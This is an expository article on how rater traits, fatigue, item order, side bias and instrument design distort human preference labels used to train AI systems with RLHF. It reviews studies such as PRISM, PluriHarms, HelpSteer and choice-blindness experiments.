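# How raters and rating conditions change human feedback on AI outputs

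## What can change a rater's judgment besides the output?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of on a goal that an engineer has written as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring a system's objective from comparisons between behaviors. Its best-known use today is in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that picking the better answer is also much easier than writing a good one.

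Raters are the people who judge AI outputs. Developers want these judgments to reflect the outputs, but the judgments also reflect the raters themselves and the conditions under which they worked.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

The standard method for training language models on human feedback goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts (users' questions or instructions), and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores any output. Third, the team trained the language model to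 produce outputs with high scores. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' rankings affected it only through the reward model.

Collection has grown since. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. Companies mostly buy such labels from vendors. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, and reports that the leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, although AI systems now produce labels far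 more cheaply. Training commonly reduces a rater's answer, whatever the scale, to a preference label, which records only which output won.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

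To turn many such labels into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every output has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The margin is output A's score minus output B's. A margin of 0 means the rater is equally likely to prefer either output, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding ten to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

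The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the current margin is 1 in favor of GPT-4's answer, the penalty is 0.31 for a label that favors GPT-4 and 1.31 for a label that favors Flan-T5. Fitting adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. If raters split 73 to 27 over pairs that the model treats alike, the total is smallest at a margin of 1, which reproduces the split regardless of what caused it.

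Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because training on the score alone will also reinforce answers that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. In the solution that Liu and colleagues give, the final odds of one answer over another equal the starting odds times $e^{\text{margin}/\tau}$, where the margin is the difference between the two answers' scores and τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ at 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. With τ at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a modest error in the margin can change the odds a lot. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. It rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption,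 so distorted labels can affect it too.

### What goes into one label

The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistency. When two outputs' scores differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual justification for the model. Each rater assigns a fixed value to each output, and a random disturbance is added to that value at the moment of choice. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then pool all the raters' labels and fit one score per output. The fitted model therefore uses the same score for raters whose values may differ, and it treats any effect of a rater's day as random noise that favors neither output.

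Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a fuller account, which they take from psychological testing and survey research. In those fields an answer has long counted as a measurement with error in it. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Their formula for a label is:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

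Here *Y* is the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and *f* is whatever process turns the ingredients into a recorded choice. Chew and colleagues had labels on single items in mind, such as whether a remark is offensive. For a preference label, the item is the prompt together with both outputs. Take the South African pair, and some invented raters:

- $\mu_j$ is the item's shared meaning, what raters in general would make of it. One answer names the president and the other names a predecessor, so this term strongly favors GPT-4.
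- $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's own stable view of this item. One rater likes the advice to check a recent source and marks "much better". Another finds it padding around a two-word answer and marks "slightly better". Both would do the same next month.
- $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty for anybody. To people who do not follow South African politics both names look plausible, and GPT-4's hedge does not help them decide. A search settles this pair, while other pairs stay ambiguous however carefully people read.
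- $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency across items. It concerns how well a rater expresses a view, and leaves the view itself alone. A rater may agree that accuracy comes first and still be a habitual skimmer who misses factual errors in every batch.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers momentary conditions. A careful rater who knows perfectly well who the president is reaches the end of a long session and clicks the wrong side. Tomorrow she would click the right one.

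For tasks with a single right answer, Chew and colleagues add such terms together on a hidden scale and pass the sum through a curve, which can be the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. With that curve, raters and their circumstances affect a label most when the two outputs are close. Taking half a point from an output lowers its chance of being preferred from 50% to 38% if the two are level, but only from 98% to 97% if it leads by 4 points.

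The five sources of variation are hard to separate because a single label reflects all of them at once. Separating them requires a crossed design, in which several raters judge the same items. To measure momentary variation within a rater, some raters must also judge the same item twice. Three to five labels per pair can show that raters differ, but not whether any one rater would have answered differently an hour later. Chew and colleagues found variation from every source in a dataset where four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, though they used two ways of scoring the same label as a substitute for repeated occasions. Public preference data seldom allows even this analysis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that such data usually lacks any record of workload, breaks or what the rater had just been reading, and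 sometimes lacks the rater's identity.

A deeper objection is that the formula assumes a rater has a view of the pair before being asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a chatbot replies to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", it is unclear what a rating of that reply would measure. They propose testing consistency by asking again later, rewording the item, changing the order and trying related items. A preference that stays the same across these tests is probably genuine. Large swings over trivial content suggest that the rater has no opinion, while swings over weighty content suggest that the rater formed one on the spot. Other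 answers reflect a confusing task.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and each may be perfectly consistent. The formula of Chew and colleagues would treat these as three personal views, when the sensible response is to fix the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract survey question, and that judgments about clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Their objection is strongest for value-laden pairs and for pairs that give raters almost nothing to judge.

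### Real disagreement, noise and bias

If 100 raters compare two outputs and 27 disagree with the majority, those 27 may want something different from an assistant. For example, when a user asks whether a celebrity is a good role model, some people want the chatbot to give a verdict and others want it to stay neutral. Collecting more labels or using more careful raters will not remove this difference in values.

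The same split can come from random label noise, meaning errors that favor no kind of output. The observed share varies less in larger samples. If the underlying share is 73%, chance typically moves the observed share by about 4 percentage points in a sample of 100 labels, and by less than half a point in a sample of 10,000. Carelessness also moves the underlying split closer to 50/50. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the margin by a reliability number for each rater. At a reliability of one half, a margin of 1 yields 62% instead of 73%, so raters still choose the better output more often, whichever kind of output it is.

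Directional bias favors one kind of output. Suppose working conditions lead raters to add half a point to the shorter answer. When the longer answer is better by one point, 62% of these raters choose it, the same share as among the careless raters. When the shorter answer is better by one point, 82% of the biased raters choose it, compared with 62% of the careless ones. A single pair is therefore not enough to distinguish the two groups, and collecting more labels does not average out the bias.

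A rater's momentary condition can add noise or bias to their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain the difference in a paper that proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but includes no measurements of raters. If rater states vary independently and center on a rater's usual judgment, they act as noise. If one state is common for a long stretch and pushes choices the same way, averaging won't remove the effect, even among raters who have no connection to one another. Shared conditions can also make labels correlated, so they carry less information. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, 100 labels with a correlation of 0.05 between any two carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Stable differences between strict and lenient raters may similarly cancel out in a mixed group, but not if a vendor has hired only strict raters.

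This complicates quality control based on agreement, such as the filter that Wang and colleagues applied. Dropping outlying labels removes accidental errors, but it also removes consistently held minority views. It doesn't remove a bias that raters share, because raters with the same bias tend to agree with each other.

Rater-caused variation is any change in a label that comes from the rater or the rating conditions while the output stays the same. It includes random noise from raters' slips and directional bias from their habits or circumstances. Chew and colleagues treat momentary error as error whether a task has one right answer or one for each rater. Stable differences in values also fit the definition, because a different rater would have produced a different label. Whether such a difference is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for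 Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes prescriptive projects, in which raters apply one belief set by guidelines, from descriptive ones, which survey what raters themselves believe. If the guidelines reward advice to check a recent source, a rater who marks GPT-4 down for giving it has made a mistake, but in a descriptive project the same label is evidence of what the rater believes.

Preference labeling falls between the two, because raters get detailed instructions and are then asked which answer they prefer. Lambert lists whether they follow the instructions or their own values as an open question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Statistics can't determine whether the right target is the average of everyone's preferences, a subgroup's preferences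 or each user's own.

Researchers can keep the outputs fixed and still vary the order in which items and answers appear, how tired the raters are, how much time they have, the instrument (the question wording, scale, screen layout and instructions), and the rater pool (the people who judge the outputs).

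## How often does the same rater give a different answer?

If raters split 73 to 27 over a pair of answers, 27% of them may firmly prefer the less popular answer, or every rater may be wavering. Asking the same raters again would show which. Raters with firm views would always repeat their first choice, while raters who choose afresh each time, with a 73% chance of picking answer A, would give the same label twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). At a margin of 2, where the chance of picking A is 88%, raters who choose afresh would repeat themselves 79% of the time. The open questions are how often real raters change their answers and whether the changes favor one kind of output.

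Most preference data can't answer them, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater rarely judges the same output twice.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. In it, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 and hid the number from the rater. People sometimes typed the same thing more than once, and models sometimes gave the same reply.

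Ghafouri and colleagues found near-duplicate prompts using a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. They kept pairs of prompts from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within a rater's own scores. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

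Many of the 136 are not true repeats. The prompts matched exactly in 135 of them, but the answers matched in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. A robustness check in the same paper gives a very different rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the paper does not explain the gap. PRISM has only 68,371 scored answers, so the larger count probably includes many pairs of different answers to the same prompt, where different scores are desirable. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often raters change their minds.

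The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game).

These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points and do not report how many exact repeats got similar scores. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended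 up in the no-opinion group, which is to be expected because the researchers treat large swings over trivial content as a sign of no opinion.

A more ordinary explanation for some of the swings is that PRISM raters saw answers alongside other answers. In the first turn of a conversation, they saw answers from up to four models, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. A rater applying the same standard might give a plain greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside a charming one. A preference label would be less affected by this.

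In later turns, raters scored two answers that the same model had generated with some randomness, and two short replies could easily be identical. The selection criteria that Ghafouri and colleagues describe for the 44 cases allow both scores to come from the same turn. In one case, a user thanks the model for its advice, and the model's reply mentions tips on investing the user's money. The rater scored this reply 100 and 50. A model is unlikely to have produced that sentence word for word in two separate conversations, so the two copies may well have appeared side by side on the screen. If so, the rater scored identical answers differently, but the case doesn't show an opinion changing over time. The greeting with three scores is stronger evidence of such a change, because no turn showed more than two answers from one model.

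### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), raters in the United States judged how harmful a user's prompt was, rather than comparing or rating model outputs. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters, for a total of 673 pairs of scores, as some ratings were missing. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 240 of these pairs (35.7%).

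However, the researchers expected four of the seven pairs to get different scores. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Those four pairs account for roughly 160 of the 240 "inconsistencies". Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in only 31 of the 392 comparisons for those pairs.

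The other three pairs make the same request in different words, at least in the judgment of the one researcher who compared them:

| Request | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app, for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
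| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

Across these three pairs, 29% of comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The differences on the security question look like random label noise, because more than a fifth of raters changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, and the average barely changed. On the reactor question, the average shifted by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that shift. It is less clear whether the shift is an error. The first wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and someone might reasonably think one sounds more reckless. It is harder to defend the scores of one rater, who gave the two wordings 100 and 0.

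### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. For this they used a different measure, which does not rely on near-duplicates. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, the researchers then divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of prompts that the same rater had judged. A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

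The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the panel's decision on 18.6% of prompts.

Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale itself. A rater who scores everything near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing the variance within a theme by the rater's overall variance deals with that extreme case, because both variances shrink together, but not with a rater who scores everything harmful near 100 and everything harmless near 0. In an invented example, a strict rater gives 90, 95 and 100 to three harmful prompts on one theme, and 0, 5 and 10 to three harmless prompts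 elsewhere, so the ratio for that theme is about 0.01. A lenient rater gives 30, 60 and 90 to the same harmful prompts and the same scores as the strict rater to the harmless ones, for a ratio of 0.56. Neither rater has contradicted themselves, but if the three harmful prompts really differ in severity, the lenient rater looks less consistent because they drew finer distinctions.

The flipped verdicts have a similar weakness. Removing raters with high ratios mostly removes lenient raters, and a stricter panel will reach different verdicts on borderline prompts however consistent its members are. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The paper doesn't compare these counts with those from a randomly chosen half, which would also flip some borderline prompts. The result shows that the choice of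 raters affects safety labels, but it is much weaker evidence that inconsistency is the cause or that the new verdicts are better.

### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when an answer they rejected is presented as the one they chose. The method, known as choice blindness, comes from a 2005 experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and usually didn't notice when the experimenter handed them the other photograph. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of those pages per person, 200 in all, showed the answer that the person had rejected.

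People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. In one case, a person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Raters who did not report a swap may still have noticed it. In 69 cases, the written justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 42 justifications clearly drew on the answer shown in its place, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some raters presumably sensed that something was wrong and carried on.

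More importantly, the swap came after the choice, when ordinary labeling would already have recorded the rater's real preference. The experiment shows that raters have a weak memory of their choices or little commitment to them, not that 91% of preference labels are unstable. A rater could forget every choice within a minute and still make the same choices the next day. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many labels flip in practice.

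The result weakens a common check on quality, which is to ask raters to explain their choices, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3. Wu found that justifications written after a swap the rater didn't report were similar in length to genuine ones and took a similar time to write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing.

### Estimates closer to a real retest

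Chew and colleagues also modeled the chance that a label departs from the consensus in VariErr, their four-rater dataset of 500 sentence pairs. They estimated how much the log-odds of a departure vary with each source of variation, and the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for "trials". For a typical rater and item, the chance of a departure was 18%. It rises to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% for a rater one standard deviation less reliable than average.

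The 0.22 reflects the researchers' choice of scoring rule, in particular whether the rule takes account of the rater's explanation, because the "trials" are just the two ways of scoring each label. It does not measure raters changing their minds.

The figure for raters reflects real differences between people, but it comes from only four of them. By the usual sampling formula, a standard deviation of 0.30 among four people is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 1.1 in the wider population. With 500 items to compare, the data can show that some items produce far more disagreement than others, but four raters are too few to show that raters in general matter less than items.

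VariErr does contain something closer to a retest. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, and marked whether each made sense. In Chew and colleagues' model, a typical rater rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels, with a range of about 2% to 21% within one standard deviation of the average. But raters can accept a label they wouldn't choose again, and these raters accepted roughly 90% of all labels, including those of colleagues who had chosen differently. The 7% figure therefore probably understates how many labels would change if the raters started afresh.

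For preferences between language models, the closest figure comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked with four models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and scored each one on a slider. The researchers turned the scores into a second ranking and compared the two. The same model came top in both rankings in 68.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which means that if no scores were tied, about 79% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

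This isn't a true retest either, because participants answered two different questions in one sitting. The change of format probably lowers agreement, while memory of their first answer probably raises it. Participants' general principles looked steadier than their particular judgments. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But Wu's participants also tended to endorse choices presented to them as their own, and 47% of PRISM-X participants edited their statement when given the chance, though mostly in small ways.

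Measuring directly how often raters repeat their preference labels would be cheap. Wu lists it as future work, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. If raters give the same answer 80% of the time, 500 repeats are enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but 20 repeats estimate one person's rate only to within about 18 points, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not to rank the other raters. Raters may remember their first answer if the repeat comes after a few minutes, and their views may have changed if it comes after several months.

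## Does the order of items or answers change the label?

A repeated item appears later in the session and after a different item, and if it is a pair of answers, the two may have swapped sides. An order effect is a change in the label caused by when an item appears or what came before it. Side bias is a tendency to favor the answer in a particular position, such as the left or the first one. The best evidence on order effects comes from tasks other than comparing AI outputs.

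### Early and late in a batch

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed labels that 908 people in the United States had given to 3,000 tweets in an earlier experiment on screen layouts. The researchers had divided the tweets at random into batches of 50, also in random order. Fifteen raters judged each batch. Each rater worked through one batch, marking whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. If position made no difference, raters would mark early and late tweets equally often.

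Raters became steadily less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as they moved through a batch. The share marked hateful started at roughly 31% and was about 2.8 percentage points lower by the last tweet. The share marked offensive started at roughly 59% and fell by about 4.5 points. The fall was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of layout and question, and the researchers found no pattern in which five.

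All 15 raters of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge is an important flaw. Nobody saw a batch's last tweet early on, so the data can't show why the rates fell. Raters may have learned what the collection was like and raised their bar for calling something offensive. A run of vile tweets may have made milder ones look harmless. Or raters may have become tired or bored, the explanation the researchers lean toward. If each rater had seen a different random order, the researchers could have compared the labels the same tweet received in many positions and after many different tweets.

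The fixed order also makes the effect less certain. Each position was filled by only 60 different tweets, one per batch. If the tweets near the end were slightly milder, all 15 raters would have marked fewer of them. The statistical tests also treat the 44,550 labels as independent, but raters of the same tweet tend to agree. If the labels from any two of those raters had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true margins of error would be more than twice as wide. The fall for offensive language would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the fall for hate speech would no longer pass the usual 5% test. Beck and colleagues got similar slopes after allowing for differences between raters and between batches, but neither adjustment can separate the effect of a tweet's content from the effect of its position.

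This kind of drift would probably harm preference labels less. A rater who becomes more lenient during a session becomes more lenient toward both answers in a pair, so their preference may not change. The drift matters more when raters judge outputs one at a time, for instance to decide whether an answer is harmful. It is worst when early and late items differ in kind, as can happen in active learning, where the model in training determines which items people label next. Beck and colleagues recommend presenting items in random order until researchers understand the causes better.

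### The previous item

The item a rater has just seen can push the next label in either direction. In a contrast effect, a good item makes the next one look worse. In assimilation, the rater starts from the previous score and adjusts it too little, so the next score ends up too close to it. In the gambler's fallacy, a rater who expects "true" and "false" to be equally common starts to expect a "false" after answering "true".

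Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing data by measuring autocorrelation, the relationship between each label and the one before it. Their basic model is:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold} + \eta$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is rater *i*'s label for item *t*, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same rater's previous label, Gold is the best available answer for the current item (usually an expert's), and η is random noise. If raters judge each item on its own, the previous label doesn't help predict the next one, so $\beta_1$ is zero. Assimilation makes $\beta_1$ positive, while contrast and the gambler's fallacy make it negative.

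Lenient raters could be mistaken for evidence of an order effect, because they give high scores one after another even if the previous item has no influence. For yes-or-no tasks, Mathur and colleagues therefore also controlled for how often the rater answered "true" on other items. For scores on a scale, they measured each score against the rater's own average.

They found sequence effects in three of the four tasks. In one, raters read about two events and marked which happened first. Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.57. In the logistic model used for such labels, this means that if an item has a 50% chance of getting a label when the previous item got the opposite label, it has a 36% chance when the previous item got the same label. The effect was weaker when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, where a 50% chance would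 fall to 46%. Neither result was significant when the researchers included all raters, some of whom had given every item the same label.

Mathur and colleagues could not tell whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy was responsible. For judgments about the order of events, the gambler's fallacy seems more likely, because contrast needs a quality that items can have more or less of, and coming first is not a matter of degree. Choosing between two answers is a similar judgment, so a rater who has just chosen the answer on the left several times may start to feel that the one on the right is due.

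The third task showed assimilation. Raters used a 100-point slider to score how well machine translations from Spanish captured the meaning of a reference translation. For raters who passed the quality checks comfortably, $\beta_1$ was 0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 3% of a standard deviation. The influence faded with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last, so there was no sign that tiredness made these raters lean more on their previous score. Among raters who failed the checks, $\beta_1$ was 0.192 and did not fade.

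Averaging over many raters did not remove the effect of order, because all the raters had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues compared translations that came after a high-scoring one with translations that came after a low-scoring one. With one rater per translation, those after a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. With averages of 15 raters, the difference was still 0.12.

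Part of that gap may be due to chance, if good translations happened to follow good ones. The regression controls for each translation's quality, and its coefficient of 0.030 implies a gap of only about 0.07. That estimate is probably too low, because no expert had scored the translations. The researchers instead measured quality by the average score from at least 15 raters, which already includes some of the effect.

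The translation systems were mixed in random order, so Mathur and colleagues expect little effect on the rankings of whole systems. But they expect the scores of individual translations to stay biased, which makes those scores a poor basis for training automatic scoring tools such as reward models. Giving each rater a different random order would turn the sequence effects into noise that averages out.

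The fourth task, scoring the emotions in news headlines, showed no effect among the more accurate raters. Raters gave six other scores between two scores for the same emotion, which may have kept the first from influencing the second.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports one rater's guess that contrast with earlier texts affected their scores. Two people scored 250 texts again after four months, on a scale from fully objective to fully subjective. One of them thought that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have begun looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective than it deserved.

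### Left or right, first or second

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic demonstration of a position effect. Shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters asked.

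Statisticians have known about side bias in paired comparisons for decades. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) cites a report of it from 1969. The usual way to describe it is to add a side term, *b*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{left preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}}+b)}}$$

A side term of 0.2 has the same effect as adding 0.2 to the score of whichever answer is on the left. This raises the left answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55% when the two answers are tied, but only from 88% to 90% when the left answer already leads by 2 points.

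Researchers can separate the side term from the quality of the answers by showing the same pair in both orders. Suppose raters prefer answer A 60% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds of choosing A are about 0.4 and 0. Their average, 0.2, is A's lead due to quality, and half their difference, also 0.2, is the side term.

Few researchers have published such measurements for people judging AI outputs, and their results vary widely. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest bias. It describes a code-editor add-on that offers programmers two AI-written completions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The software put the completions in random order, yet the top one won 86% of 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, which corresponds to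 a side term of about 1.8. With that bias, a bottom completion that would otherwise win 88% of the time would win only 55%.

Chi and colleagues concluded that users were not pressing the easier key by reflex, because the median user took 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds is enough time to read the top completion, find it good enough and ignore the other. Consistent with this, users who chose the top completion took no longer when the two were similar, whereas users who chose the bottom one did, as people do when they compare closely. If many of those who chose the top completion never read the bottom one, the 86% is weak evidence about raters whose job is to compare two answers, although it shows how much an interface can influence a vote.

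Ordinary preference data shows a much smaller imbalance. In the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties after averaging. If the responses were equally good overall, this gap would correspond to a side term of about 0.13 in favor of the second. The researchers suggest that raters may favor what they read last, but also note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

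Most of the imbalance comes from slight preferences, which went to the second response in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%. Stronger preferences were almost even, at 23.1% for the second and 21.7% for the first. Raters couldn't call two valid responses equally good, so some who were undecided may have chosen the second. If the second response had more often come from a better model, it should have received noticeably more of the stronger preferences too. The pattern therefore suggests side bias but doesn't prove it.

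Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, used the better design, showing people pairs of AI answers in both orders. They counted how often a rater chose the same position both times, and so a different answer each time. They reported 20% of pairs, which appears to be the larger of two shares, one for choosing the first position twice and one for choosing the second twice. Raters choosing at random would choose each position twice in about 25% of pairs.

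Raters who merely waver will also choose the same position twice fairly often, so side bias can be judged from the ratio of the two shares but not from the comparison with coin flips. Under the formula above, and if raters don't remember their first choice, this ratio equals $e^{2b}$, however good the two answers are. Shares of 20% each would mean no side bias, while shares of 20% and 10% would mean a side term of 0.35. Koo and colleagues give only one figure for people, so the ratio can't be calculated. The figure does imply that raters reversed their preference on between 20% and 40% of pairs when the answers swapped places, which is closer to a direct retest of preference labels than most public data allows.

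*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two AI answers almost exactly 50% of the time, whereas three AI judges favored the second. The human result is probably not evidence against side bias, because the paper's wording suggests that the 50% comes from the researchers' own shuffling. If they shuffled the answers after people had voted, the human share would be near 50% however biased the raters were.

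A change at the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange provides firmer evidence, though about answers written by people. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compares users' choices under the two orderings. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when there are only two answers. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

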